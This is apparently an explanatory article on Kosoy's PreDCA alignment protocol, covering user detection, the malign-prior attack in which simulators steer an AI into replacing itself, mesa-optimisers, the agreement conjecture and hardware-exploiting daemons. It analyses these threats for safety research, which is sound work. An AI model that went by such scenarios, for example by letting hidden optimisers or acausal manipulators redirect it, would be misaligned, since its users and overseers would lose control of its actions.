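One direction is easier to measure than the other. The user can see every symbol the AI displays, so the mutual information between the AI's actions and the user's observations is nearly maximal. But the AI's sensors cannot pick up every nerve signal that leaves the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggested choosing t in advance so that only the user should be in the intersection, and then selecting the agent that remains there at the highest threshold of mutual information.

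How tight the connection looks also depends on where the boundary between the user and the world lies. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy asks whether a person's outputs are muscle contractions or electrical signals at the surface of the brain, and whether an inner monologue counts as input or output. The AI sees all of the user's actions if they are keystrokes, but only a small part of them if they are nerve signals. Kosoy hopes the bridge transform and a measure of agency will together determine the boundary, but she does not know where it would fall for humans.

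Kosoy's theory also lets an agent run computations on an external computer, which she calls the envelope. A description of the agent has to include what the envelope's answers mean. She requires the physical state to determine the result of any computation the agent has supposedly run there. For example, an operator who remembers getting 391 from a calculator exists as described only if the world contains that result. She thinks this condition is necessary but perhaps too weak, because it doesn't seem to establish that the computation caused what the agent observed.

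### From the nearest agent to a threshold

By late 2022, Kosoy had replaced the search for the single nearest agent with a fixed threshold. Every agent in close enough contact with the AI counts as a user, and the AI discards any hypothesis that doesn't have exactly one user. The nearest-agent rule always selects an agent, so someone simulating the AI's world might be selected just by being slightly nearer to the AI than the real user. Under the threshold rule, a hypothesis containing both of them would have two users, so the AI would discard it.

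But the rule can also discard the true hypothesis. If the cat is watching the screen and pawing at the keyboard, and it scores highly enough as an agent, the true hypothesis has two users. The AI would then drop that hypothesis and act on whichever false ones were left. A second operator at the terminal would have the same effect. For now, Kosoy assumes a single user and leaves the case of groups to the reader.

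In the 2023 version, the AI is turned on in a room with the user, who can see all its outputs on a terminal while it watches through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop early in the AI's history that no other agent shares. In a footnote, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, a film in which a scientist's teleporter merges him with an unnoticed insect. Engineers know how to keep a room empty. Setting the threshold is harder because it has to include the user and exclude a cat, for example, and nobody has calculated the agency score of either.

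The threshold rule is more specific than the first proposal, but it is not yet a full definition. Mutual information has an exact meaning, but Kosoy has not given values for the amount of contact, the level of agency or t. No one has proved that any choice of values would single out the user.

### The user before the AI

The AI also uses causality to find where on the user's timeline its influence begins, and it serves the user as he was before that point. It can draw on more than what he actually did, because the theory treats an agent as a program, which also determines how he would have responded in other situations.

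Many different programs would have behaved as the operator did up to nine o'clock, but some would respond quite differently from him in situations he has never faced. In Leake's summary, the AI chooses the candidate with the highest agency score. In 2023, Kosoy wrote that the protocol still needs a way to choose between equivalent programs, probably based on the length of their descriptions.

The AI cannot observe the past directly, so it has to reconstruct it from present evidence such as photographs and purchases. One reader asked Soto what would happen if someone destroyed or faked that evidence. Soto answered that tampering leaves physical traces, which a sufficiently capable AI would notice. The reader agreed that traces would remain but asked whether they would be enough and whether the loss could be bounded, since blowing up many things at once might destroy more than the AI could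 recover. Another commenter thought a person's digital footprint would be enough, because the AI needs to know the person's preferences and doesn't need to recreate every detail of their life.

Soto could not give a bound, but he argued that an AI too weak to reconstruct the past would probably also misunderstand its present surroundings and be easy to turn off. He conceded that if accurate reconstruction is physically impossible, PreDCA might be slightly more dangerous even with an extremely capable system.

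### Applying the bridge transform twice

Kosoy also sketched another account of causality, which she thought might be more elegant. The bridge transform finds the programs whose outputs make a difference to the physical world. A second application can find the programs that make a difference to whether other programs run:

1. Apply the transform to Θ, which gives a belief about triples (y, α, x).
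2. Choose a set Q of programs, such as the AI's source code on each possible input. Keep y and the part of α that concerns Q, and forget the physical state x.
3. Treat what remains of α as if it were the physical state, and apply the transform again.

The new set α shows which programs affect whether the programs in Q run. If Q contains every program, α gives the list of running programs, as Proposition 2.8 implies. The method also covers how agents affect each other's observations. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that saying a program runs on a certain input is the same as saying a particular computation runs.

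There are two natural ways to reduce α to the programs in Q in the second step, and Kosoy wrote that she was "not entirely sure what's correct here". One way ignores all other programs. Suppose physics determines that programs q and r output the same bit, but not which bit, so that α = {00, 11}. If Q contains only q, this method reduces α to {0, 1} and loses the connection with r. The other way is analogous to the construction in Proposition 2.16.

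Whichever way is right, a hypothesis that already implies what H does would still cause trouble. The second application would count an agent whose actions are certain as affecting the AI, even if the agent had nothing to do with it, just as the universe always seems to be running 2 + 2. The hard counterfactual makes the opposite error and misses such agents. The transform itself has proved properties, but its use as a test of causality is at most a definition, and an incomplete one until someone settles the second step.

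### Benign, malign and irrelevant precursors

In the 2022 version, the AI also had to sort precursors into three classes. Kosoy wanted a rough classifier that meets the following requirements:

- It classifies humans as benign.
- It finds at least one malign precursor in most malign simulation hypotheses, measured by their probability.
- In the ordinary hypothesis, where the AI is not in a simulation, it classifies non-human agents in the AI's past as irrelevant.

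For simulation hypotheses, the classifier can miss some malign agents, as long as it recognises one in most of the hypotheses that contain them. It should classify the operator and his colleague as benign and the cat as irrelevant.

The distant aliens are harder to classify. If they are real, they belong to the AI's ordinary past, so the classifier should label them irrelevant. But under Kosoy's outline, the AI also discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If such aliens exist, applying that rule literally would discard the true hypothesis. The classifier would have to distinguish aliens who merely could have visited from aliens who are running a simulation, and both might be equally intelligent.

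To pick out the user, Kosoy suggested using an agent's g and computing needs, along with information about other AI systems and a very rough model of humans based on neuroscience. Leake's summary similarly requires the user's g to fall in the range expected for humans, in the hope of excluding superintelligent attackers. Nobody knows what that range is, and a powerful agent with a short program could have a low g. The classifier has only ever been a list of desired properties and possible ingredients, and is graded informal.

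In *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much. The AI considers so many hypotheses that some may contain attackers who resemble humans as closely as the details of its search allow, and the model would have to be very precise to tell the two apart. The model could also describe only the computational side of human thought. To check for physical features such as neurons, the AI would have to recognise them in whatever terms each hypothesis uses to describe matter, which is an unsolved problem. Physical features would also give attackers more superficial signs to imitate.

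Kosoy answered that she no longer thought such a model necessary. The threshold rule identifies the user by position, as the one agent in close contact with the AI, so the AI doesn't have to know what a human is. She had earlier thought that user detection would probably not replace the search for malign agents, because a simulation might be cleverly arranged to make a malign agent the user. She changed her mind about the classifier mainly because of the agreement conjecture. She acknowledged that some filtering remains, though it is less complex than before.

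This removes the least developed part of the protocol, but then nothing checks whether the selected agent is human. If an attacker were the only agent inside the threshold, the count would be correct and the AI would serve the attacker.

### A user too coarse to count as an agent

That could happen if a simulation reproduced the user only roughly. Kosoy raised this possibility in her exchange with Soto and called it more concerning than a slight delay in the user's responses. If the simulation produces what the AI sees of the operator, such as his face, his typing and his answers, but does not compute everything his brain would do, then his program is not running in full and the agent detector may not register him. The AI then discards the hypothesis, which does no harm, unless the detector finds another agent in close contact, in which case the AI treats that agent as the user.

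The difficulty arises because roughly predicting a person does not count as running that person, so a crude model of the user is not the user. The same rule is helpful elsewhere, since it means that a crude model of someone being tortured is not a tortured person.

Kosoy offered two possible solutions. The theory might define a "coarse grained agent" and allow such agents to be users. Alternatively, every rough copy of an agent might turn out to be a genuine agent with much the same goals, in which case the AI would infer roughly the right ones without any change to the protocol. She thought deciding between the two would probably require working out more of the mathematics.

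In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* added a reason to doubt that the problem arises. The simulated user has to be accurate enough that the AI cannot distinguish the simulation from reality. An AI that talks to its user for months, and can ask anything, would be hard to fool with a rough copy. But the AI observes only what the user says and does, and a copy could reproduce that accurately while omitting much of what determines the user's values. If the problem does arise, the article suggests an agent detector that also accepts low-fidelity simulations.

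A looser detector could mistake the real operator for several agents. His brain also determines the output of many simplified versions of him, since a rough summary of his responses follows from the responses. If the detector counted each version as a separate agent, the true hypothesis would contain several users and the threshold rule would discard it. The detector would need a rule for treating them all as one person, and so far neither that rule nor a definition of a coarse-grained agent exists.

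## Malign hypotheses and the agreement conjecture

PreDCA looks for the user separately in every hypothesis, so what the AI does also depends on which hypotheses it believes. Kosoy worries that an agent in another universe could influence those beliefs without interacting with the AI. Her defence originally relied on a filter for suspicious hypotheses, but now relies mainly on a conjecture that the AI and its user would come to believe the same things.

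### An attack from another universe

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the underlying problem, known as the malign prior. In this scenario, the inhabitants of a universe with simple laws of physics want to control ours. They work out that people here are building a powerful AI, and they simulate that AI and everything it observes. They store the simulated observations somewhere easy to describe in basic physics, such as the spins of particles, as Kosoy explained to Filan.

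The AI's observations fit both the real world and the simulation, so it prefers whichever hypothesis is simpler. A Cartesian AI needs bridge rules in either case. The rules for the real world have to identify one camera on one planet and translate its state into pixels, while the rules for the simulation only have to specify where the simulators keep their record.

Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe our physics and another 300 for the bridge rules, while it takes 550 bits to describe the simulators' physics and another 150 to specify how to read their record. The simulation hypothesis is then 100 bits shorter, so the AI considers it 2^100 times more probable. The simulation hypothesis also seems to explain why the AI is this machine and not a clump of dust in outer space, which the ordinary hypothesis treats as arbitrary. Under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators chose this machine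 because it was going to be powerful.

The simulators now control what the AI expects to happen. They reproduce reality faithfully until a moment they choose. Then they make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a program they have designed, and something horrible if it does not. The AI replaces itself, and nothing wonderful happens. This refutes the hypothesis, but the original AI no longer exists. Filan described a variant in which the AI expects a disaster if it ever departs from a certain policy. It never departs, so it never discovers that the disaster would not have happened. Kosoy thinks an AI that only makes predictions is vulnerable too, because the simulators can steer it towards a prediction with irreversible consequences.

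This is an acausal attack. It works only because the AI can reason about what the simulators would do, since no signal passes from them to the AI.

Kosoy and Appel argue that experience does not solve the problem, although an agent that favours simple hypotheses needs only a limited number of mistakes to learn even long bridge rules. Mistakes quickly eliminate hypotheses that predict badly, but a malign hypothesis predicts well until the moment that matters. If it starts with an advantage of 500 bits, ordinary evidence will not remove that advantage in time.

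Kosoy admits that the story sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. One critic objected that an AI would waste resources if it ran a hypothesis much smarter than itself. She answered that the AI would only reason about the attacker, not simulate it. To do so, it would need what she calls metacosmology, a theory of which civilisations exist across possible universes and what they want. Another researcher found it hard to imagine believing any argument of that kind with more than 95 per cent confidence. Kosoy attributed this to our ignorance of metacosmology, and suggested imagining that it alone explained the exact values of some physical constants.

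In that case, though, the AI might be right to believe in the simulation. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a former sceptic says he used to think that if ideal reasoning takes the simulators seriously, people should too, and "it's not really an attack at all". He changed his mind somewhat after talking with Kosoy and several other researchers.

Kosoy still calls it an attack because the conclusion depends on who is reasoning. An AI that will shape the future is worth deceiving, but nobody would build a simulation to deceive a person with little influence, such as a milkmaid. A user who sees the same evidence as the AI may therefore have no reason to accept a hypothesis that the AI finds overwhelmingly likely.

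### What physicalism changes

Physicalist hypotheses contain no bridge rules, so the simulators lose the advantage of being easy to read. In the example, the comparison is now between 500 bits for the real world and 550 for the simulators' physics, so the AI considers the real world 2^50 times more probable. But if the simulators' physics took 480 bits, their hypothesis would still be about a million times more probable than the true one.

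Kosoy and Appel accept that acausal attacks on physicalist agents remain possible, but claim that malign hypotheses would no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. The AI could then defend itself by requiring some form of consensus among hypotheses, for example by taking only actions that are acceptable under every hypothesis with appreciable weight.

A critic replied that consensus methods fail if malign hypotheses hold more than about 99.9999999 per cent of the probability. For these methods to work, the description of the true hypothesis must be no more than 30 bits longer than those of its malign rivals, and the critic doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not. The challenge is reasonable, but neither of them could calculate the difference. The claim that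 physicalism weakens the attack is informal. Kosoy and Appel have not defined the prior that would assign the weights, and they have no theorem comparing the weights of malign and true hypotheses.

This danger also helps explain why PreDCA defines goals over computations. If the AI valued paperclips, it would need a translation from each hypothesis's physics into paperclips, and simulators could regain their lost advantage by arranging their world to make that translation short.

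Kosoy has considered whether a Cartesian AI might discover physicalism without help. One of its hypotheses could be a physicalist agent whose goal is to succeed as a hypothesis. Such a hypothesis might protect the AI from simulators, but it would put another agent with its own goals inside the AI.

### Why an unwanted optimiser would be a hypothesis

Alignment researchers call such an agent a mesa-optimiser, meaning an optimiser that a learning process produces by accident, with goals that nobody chose. Preventing such agents is the problem of inner alignment. Kosoy argued in 2022 that PreDCA could solve it, but none of the steps in her argument is a theorem.

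| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| The AI learns hypotheses and computes its policy from them, instead of learning a policy directly | Assumption about the design |
| Computing the policy cannot create a mesa-optimiser, because it involves no learning | Assumption, which Kosoy states as a suspicion |
| Any mesa-optimiser must therefore come from a hypothesis | Inference from the steps above, valid only if the updating procedure contains no optimiser of its own |
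| Any plausible physicalist hypothesis that contains a mesa-optimiser looks like a malign simulation | Assumption |
| The AI discards such hypotheses, or they do no harm | Informal if it relies on the classifier, conjectured if it relies on agreement |

Kosoy notes that modern systems often do not clearly separate learning from computing a policy. A system that learns by trial and error how to act under a given hypothesis might, in doing so, also learn a function that estimates how good each situation is. She would count this function as part of the hypothesis, which keeps the argument consistent. But the function is not a belief about programs and physics, so it is unclear how the AI would apply the bridge transform to it and look for agents in it.

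Kosoy gives little support for the claim that a hypothesis containing a mesa-optimiser looks like a malign simulation. The resemblance is clear when the optimiser gains influence by predicting well and then misleads the AI at a crucial moment, but nobody has shown that every harmful optimiser must work this way.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's approach to inner alignment is to have the AI maximise the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs. She calls the part about beliefs epistemic alignment. An AI that starts from very different beliefs might settle on a hypothesis that the user would never have endorsed, such as one that contains a malign agent. An AI that starts from the user's beliefs can still learn more than the user, because it can gather more evidence. The question is then whether the two would continue to agree as they learn.

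### The conjecture

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event if those probabilities are common knowledge. For example, one agent cannot give rain a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.4 if each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

Two Cartesian agents do not really have a common prior, even if their priors are identical as formulas. Each prior is about the agent's own actions and observations, so the same formula refers to different things. Kosoy conjectures that physicalism removes this obstacle. Her 2022 version concerns two agents, Alice and Bobcat, who meet the following conditions:

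1. They share the same physical universe.
2. They are in close enough causal contact that each can see what the other sees.
3. Neither has a privileged location in the universe.
4. They start from similar or compatible priors.
5. They have similar utility functions, though Kosoy was not sure this condition is needed.

The conjecture is that their beliefs converge to similar or compatible ones, however complicated it is to translate between their points of view.

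Kosoy gives two reasons for expecting this. First, without bridge rules, a difference in location no longer produces a difference in probability. Second, a simulation detailed enough to fool Bobcat indefinitely has to include a detailed simulation of Alice, because Bobcat can see her. Alice identifies herself with her program, wherever it runs, so she must consider it possible that she is in that simulation too. Even simulators who care only about Bobcat therefore give Alice the same reason to believe in them.

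In the shorter 2023 version, which she names the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, Kosoy proposes that two physicalist agents in the same universe will converge to similar posteriors (beliefs after taking the evidence into account) if they have similar priors and share most of their evidence. She does not explain why she left out the condition on utility functions, and she still calls the conjecture informal. No proof, refutation or more precise statement seems to have appeared by October 2026.

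The conjecture is hard to state precisely, partly because it is about posteriors, and Kosoy says in a footnote that physicalism has no real rule for updating beliefs. Physicalism evaluates complete policies in advance, so an agent has no well-defined posterior in general. She means that the agents would agree in some "behaviorist" sense, which she has not defined.

Aumann's proof does not carry over directly either. In *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023) caution that the theorem applies to classical probability and cannot be assumed to hold for agents who observe quantum phenomena. Infra-Bayesian beliefs are not quantum, but the same caution applies because they are not single probability distributions. Aumann's agents also know each other's opinions exactly, whereas Kosoy's have only similar priors and mostly shared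 evidence.

### From agreement to safety

Kosoy thinks that if the conjecture is true, PreDCA might be safe without any explicit filter for malign hypotheses. Every hypothesis the AI came to believe would include the user, in close enough contact with the AI to be identified correctly. These hypotheses would also be compatible with the user's beliefs, apart from differences due to the AI's better reasoning. A mesa-optimiser could survive only as part of a hypothesis that the user should also believe, and under that hypothesis the AI would still be serving the user.

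The argument does not require the AI to reject every simulation hypothesis. If there were good evidence for simulators, the user and the AI would both believe in them, and the AI would act as the user would want in a simulated world. But a malign hypothesis that convinced both of them could still be false, and could lead the AI to do something disastrous in the real world. To rule that out, Kosoy also needs her informal claim that physicalism removes the simulators' advantage.

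Another difficulty is that the conjecture says beliefs converge eventually, but the attack needs only one irreversible decision, which the AI might make before then. Kosoy acknowledges a version of this problem. The user's prior would differ somewhat from the one that engineers give the AI, which she compares to measuring simplicity in two programming languages. In her view, the difference matters only because some mistakes are permanent, and even then "perhaps not critically". She suggests that the protocol might have to make more use of the user's inferred prior.

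Two of the conditions may also fail for a human user. The conjecture covers only physicalist agents, and Kosoy says it is unclear whether a person is one. An AI that reads millions of documents would soon have much evidence that its user has never seen. The argument might also not cover a simulation with only a rough copy of the user, since the user would not identify with the copy.

### When agreement needs shared goals

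The condition about utility functions may make the argument circular, and Kosoy concedes that this could make the whole thing "a useless tautology". The AI is supposed to acquire the user's utility function by finding the right user in the right hypotheses, and Kosoy wants the agreement theorem to guarantee that it finds them. If the theorem applies only to agents that already have similar utility functions, it guarantees success only in cases where the AI has already succeeded.

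The condition may be necessary because an infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case, and which case is worst depends on its goals. If two agents believe that the probability of a one lies between 0.3 and 0.45, an agent that benefits from a one acts as if it were 0.3, and an agent that benefits from a zero acts as if it were 0.45. Their beliefs are identical but would look different to someone who judged them by their behaviour. If agreement has to be behavioural, as Kosoy's footnote suggests, it may require similar goals.

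Kosoy hopes that the circularity can be resolved with something like Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that refer to their own provability. Suppose two programs in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem implies that both find a proof and cooperate, even though each program's decision depends on the other's. Kosoy calls the resemblance to PreDCA vague and has not worked out an equivalent argument.

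### Optimisers in the updating procedure

Soto challenged the inference that a mesa-optimiser must come from a hypothesis. He argued that a brute-force search over all hypotheses would be too simple to hide an agent, but a realistic AI would use complicated shortcuts, and an optimiser could form partly or wholly inside them. Checking individual hypotheses would not find it, because no single hypothesis would contain all of it. Such an optimiser could favour hypotheses that describe the user almost correctly, with small errors chosen to influence the AI's actions.

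Soto dropped the objection when Kosoy answered that the AI's learning algorithm must come with a convergence guarantee. If a theorem guarantees what the algorithm converges to, an optimiser inside it cannot permanently change the result. But one of her precedents for such a guarantee, learning to act in a small environment, requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, and infra-Bayesianism exists because a real AI's hypotheses may not include it. A guarantee of eventual convergence would also place few limits on what the optimiser could do before the algorithm converges.

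### A search too large to prune

Soto's main worry is that weeding out malign hypotheses could be as hard as alignment itself. The AI's hypotheses determine its actions, so the space of hypotheses might be as large as the space of possible programs for the AI. He saw no reason why removing the malign hypotheses should be easier than finding a safe program.

Soto also proposed an attack on the threshold rule, which identifies the user as the one agent in close causal contact with the AI. Simulators could alter details that the AI had not observed, putting themselves inside the threshold and the user outside it. Kosoy answered that the AI will reject a simulation that doesn't match reality as the AI sees it. The simulation must therefore compute how the AI and the user respond to each other, so the simulators cannot loosen the connection between them. Soto replied that the simulators might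 still slightly delay signals in parts of the user's brain that the AI could not observe. Kosoy said a slight delay would leave the user inside the threshold. Soto concluded that the attack would need a simulation with only a rough copy of the user.

Kosoy's comparison with cryptography persuaded Soto that the variety of attacks does not by itself rule out a defence. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as a simple cipher shows. Suppose a sender tosses a fair coin for each bit of a message to decide whether to flip it, and shares the results only with the recipient. Every possible encrypted text is then equally likely whatever the message was, so no attack can recover the message from it. For most practical protocols, cryptographers instead show that any successful attack would also solve a problem that they believe no computer can solve quickly.

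A large space of attacks is therefore no obstacle if all of them share a feature that makes them fail. Kosoy argues that any simulation good enough to fool the AI indefinitely must contain the user. This is a candidate for such a feature, and it gives the comparison with cryptography some substance. But cryptographers first define what counts as a successful attack and what the attacker can do. Kosoy has no formal definition of a malign hypothesis, and it isn't clear what limits a proof could place on simulators in an arbitrary universe.

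### Attacks through the AI's own computer

A harmful program might also escape its intended role by exploiting the hardware that runs it. Kosoy calls such programs non-Cartesian daemons and considers them notoriously difficult to handle. She knew of only two methods for handling them in other protocols. One is to compute on encrypted data, so that the program cannot tell what it is influencing. The other is quantilisation, in which the AI picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. She would apply it to the AI's choice of what to run on its external computer.

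She thought in 2022 that PreDCA might need neither. If an attack can begin only when the AI chooses to run something on that computer, a malign hypothesis has to influence that choice first. The AI filters out malign hypotheses, so they never do. This argument depends on the filter, so in the version without one, agreement would have to prevent the same choices.

Kosoy gave Soto a different defence. She assumed that the AI's core processor is too weak to launch an attack by itself, and treated attacks as harmful side effects of running programs on the external computer. The AI's prior should then reflect that the vast majority of programs do not hack the machine they run on. If the AI overestimates the risk of side effects, it will not run the computations it needs to learn, but if it underestimates the risk, it may run a dangerous one. She hopes engineers can find a balance, which should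 be easier on more secure hardware. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also proposes slightly randomising the code that the AI runs, so that a program written to exploit one exact sequence of instructions is less likely to work. These defences are all informal, and engineers would have to verify the assumption about the core processor on a real machine.

### The grade for this step

Nobody has proved any part of the defence against malign hypotheses. The agreement conjecture counts as "conjectured" only loosely, because Kosoy has not yet stated it mathematically. The inner-alignment argument and the defences against hardware attacks are informal.

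A definition of agreement between physicalist agents would be the most useful next result, even without a proof of the conjecture. Researchers could then test it on two agents in a small world and look for counterexamples like the one that disproved Kosoy's conjecture about utility functions.

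## Acting on the utility function and learning to do so

Once the AI has a utility function for the user in each hypothesis, it must choose a policy that serves those functions well. Kosoy and Appel have defined how a physicalist agent scores a policy and proved that this score equals the ordinary one in worlds with a clean boundary between agent and environment. No one has yet proved that a physicalist agent can learn to achieve a good score. The search for the best policy and the rule for combining the goals of different possible users exist only in outline.

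### How the AI scores a policy

The AI scores a candidate policy π as follows:

1. Apply the bridge transform to every hypothesis, drop the physical state, and mix the results according to the prior ζ. This gives a belief Br(ζ) about pairs (y, α), where y gives the output of every program and α contains the computational universes that physics leaves open.
2. Keep only the contributions that put all their weight on C(π), the set of pairs consistent with the AI following π.
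3. Find the highest expected loss among the contributions that remain.

In symbols, for a loss function L,

Lpol(π) = max Σ θ(y, α) L(y, α), over all θ in Br(ζ) with supp θ ⊆ C(π).

The AI prefers the policy with the lowest Lpol. The definition of Lpol uses one loss function, but PreDCA may find a different user in each hypothesis. The worst case for a mixture of hypotheses is the weighted sum of their worst cases, so the AI can score each hypothesis by the loss of the user found in it and add up the weighted scores.

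Suppose the AI gives one hypothesis a weight of 0.75 and another 0.25. Under the first, policy A has a loss between 0.1 and 0.5, and policy B has a loss of 0.6. Under the second, A has a loss of 0.9, and B has a loss between 0.2 and 0.4. The AI uses the highest loss in each range, so A scores 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6 and B scores 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. It chooses B because B's score is lower. An agent that used the midpoint of each range would get 0.45 for A and 0.525 for B, and would choose A.

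Evidence affects the AI's choice even though the rule has no separate step for learning from it. If the AI sees a red room, its response matters only under hypotheses in which the universe runs the AI's code on that input. Hypotheses that predicted a green room add the same loss however the AI responds to a red one.

Hypotheses that predict the AI's existence also have more influence on its choice of policy. Suppose a hypothesis with weight 0.9 never runs the AI's code and has a loss of 0.5 under any policy. A second hypothesis, with weight 0.1, has a loss of 0.2 under policy A and 0.8 under policy B. The weighted totals are 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, and the difference comes entirely from the less likely hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel count this as an advantage over Cartesian agents, which take their own existence for granted. They add that a hypothesis with too many copies of the AI usually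 has little influence too, because everything happens regardless of what the AI chooses.

The score also depends on the AI's source code, which the AI can obtain by quining, a technique that lets a program access its own text. A program can sometimes refer to itself consistently in more than one way, so the theory can recommend different actions to different programs facing the same problem. Kosoy thinks this might help with some puzzles in which an agent of this kind does worse than one that considers only the causal effects of its actions.

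### Which worlds are consistent with a policy

The set C(π) comes from Definition 1.5 in Kosoy and Appel's article. Let h be a history, meaning a sequence of past actions and observations. In a given pair (y, α), the AI is responsible for its response to h if both of these conditions hold:

- For every action that h records, the AI's code outputs that action on the history leading up to it, in every member of α.
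- Some complete sequence of actions and observations that begins with h is compatible with the program outputs in y.

The pair belongs to C(π) if, according to y, the AI's code responds to every such h as π prescribes.

The first condition excludes copies of the AI with fake memories. Suppose someone starts a copy that remembers opening a valve yesterday, even though the AI's code, given yesterday's input, would have left the valve shut. When the AI decides what to do after really opening a valve, it can ignore that copy.

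The second condition covers the computer on which the AI runs other programs. If h records the result of a calculation as 391 but the result in y is 392, the computer has malfunctioned and the AI is not responsible for what it does next.

Kosoy and Appel called the definition tentative, with only one result to support it, and hoped to test it with a theorem about learning. If an experiment that sacrifices little utility reveals which hypothesis is true, a good agent should run it and do almost as well from then on as one that already knew the answer. A sound definition of consistency ought to make this provable.

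### Agreement with ordinary decision theory

The strongest proved results about the score concern worlds where the agent is separate from its environment. Kosoy and Appel start with a causal law, which assigns to each policy a convex set of distributions over complete sequences of actions and observations. The law behaves like a set of ordinary environments, any of which the agent might face. They turn it into a physicalist hypothesis by treating the sequence as the physical state and the agent's policy as an unknown mathematical fact.

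Under the bridge transform, the universe then runs the agent's code on exactly the histories that occur. By Corollary 4.3, every policy's physicalist score equals its ordinary worst-case expected loss under the law. The law must also predict only computer readings consistent with the agent's policy. Together, these assumptions rule out using the computer to simulate the agent on a history other than its actual past.

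Corollary 4.5 extends the equality to worlds with other programs. It assumes no entanglement, meaning that beliefs about those programs do not depend on the agent's policy. By Proposition 4.4, the bridge transform then lies between two extremes, one in which physics settles every other program's output and one in which it settles none. The corollary concerns selfish agents, whose loss depends only on their own experiences, so the score is the same at both extremes.

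The equality can fail if something in the world predicts the agent by running its code. An ordinary agent counts only the loss from what actually happens to it, but a selfish physicalist agent may also count the loss in the simulation, because it regards the simulation as another of its own experiences. Kosoy and Appel expected that non-selfish agents could avoid this problem. For selfish agents, they suggested using the monotonicity principle. If the predictor switches its simulations off, the simulated copies are not the best-off ones and drop out of the calculation. The 2025 revision removes that principle, so it would need another argument for selfish agents.

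These corollaries are a sanity check, because if the physicalist score had disagreed with ordinary theory even in a world with a clean boundary, the bridge transform or Definition 1.5 would have been wrong. But the corollaries compare scores under a given law, and an agent in the real world has to discover the law while acting. They also cover only selfish agents, whereas PreDCA's AI works for someone else.

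Physicalist agents would rarely rely on this special case. A causal law translated into a physicalist hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, which makes the hypothesis longer. If the code adds 10,000 bits, a simplicity prior reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of 2^10,000. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an intelligent physicalist agent considers a world with a built-in boundary very unlikely.

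### What was still missing in 2021

Kosoy and Appel ended their article with a list of future work. Kosoy has since added notes to it that point to progress on infinite sets, monotonicity, quantum mechanics and alignment protocols. She has not added notes to the items on regret bounds, the prior or stochastic ontologies. Her note on uncertainty covers only source code.

| Missing in 2021 | Why PreDCA needs it | Work since then |
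|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds for physicalist agents | To show that the AI learns to serve the user well | A proposed definition of learning, without a theorem |
| A natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses | To determine how much weight each possible world gets | A sketch |
| Loss functions based on theories that involve chance | To express goals about a world with random events | No published solution known |
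| Uncertainty about the loss function | To act when several goals fit the user's behaviour | Quining may remove the need for uncertainty about source code, but not about goals |

Kosoy sketches a prior in a later note on learning. In the sketch, a short program is given the true computational universe y and decides whether another universe y′ belongs to α. It can look up program outputs in both universes and use two supplies of bits, one random and one subject to Knightian uncertainty. It may exclude y′ only after finding a program whose output differs between y and y′. This ensures that α always contains y, as the theory requires. The sketch makes the missing prior more concrete, but there is no proof that it gives malign hypotheses less weight than true ones.

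The list also includes simple worlds for testing the theory. Learning theorists often study Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. A physicalist counterpart might be a chain of states whose transitions depend on the outputs of programs. Such examples would be well suited to trying out a first regret bound.

### What a physicalist agent could learn

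A useful regret bound shows that the average loss per step from not knowing the true hypothesis at the start shrinks to zero. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives a simple case in which no such bound is possible. In one environment, action A leads to a reward of −1 at every later step and action B to a reward of +1. In another, the actions have the opposite effects. Because the agent can't undo its choice, it loses 2 per step in the first environment if it chooses A, 2 per step in the second if it chooses B, and an average of 1 per step in both if it tosses a coin.

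Learning theorists call such irreversible situations traps, and the real world is full of them. An AI cannot safely use trial and error to find out whether an experiment would kill its user. Kosoy concludes that agents cannot, in general, learn hypotheses about the physical universe with guaranteed low regret. She proposes that a physicalist agent should instead learn about mathematics, where running another program is usually harmless.

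Her proposed agent has three modules. The Simulator is a computer that runs thought experiments, the Learner decides which ones to run, and the Controller acts in the outside world. During training, the Learner uses the Simulator's results to write a program, which the Controller runs during deployment. The learning condition requires the agent's regret to approach zero as computing resources grow, even counting only worlds in which the agent exists.

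The Learner must choose some of its experiments at random, because an adversary that knew which programs it would sample could misrepresent just those programs. If the universe contains many copies of the agent, some copy will make even an improbable random choice, so Kosoy's measure of loss tolerates small differences in probability. It also ignores the side effects of running programs on the Simulator. She argues that ignoring them is fairly safe because the training algorithm receives no information about the outside world and is unlikely to learn how to attack it.

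A proof that some algorithm meets this condition would not guarantee that the agent plans well for the real world. The agent learns the mathematics it needs to plan well under its prior about physics, but the prior itself stays fixed. If the prior gives too much weight to malign simulations, the agent may plan very well for the wrong world. A regret bound of this kind could therefore guarantee good planning in the real world only once the problem of the prior is solved.

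Another limit remains after the 2025 revision. Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can never learn with confidence that it is not. If the user mainly wants certain computations not to happen, the AI may never be able to confirm that it has succeeded.

### Learning theorems for ordinary agents

A year after publishing the physicalist theory, Kosoy wrote that she had mostly been working on regret bounds for infra-Bayesian bandits and had made little progress on physicalism's open problems. In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a payoff, and it has to balance trying unfamiliar options against using the best one found so far.

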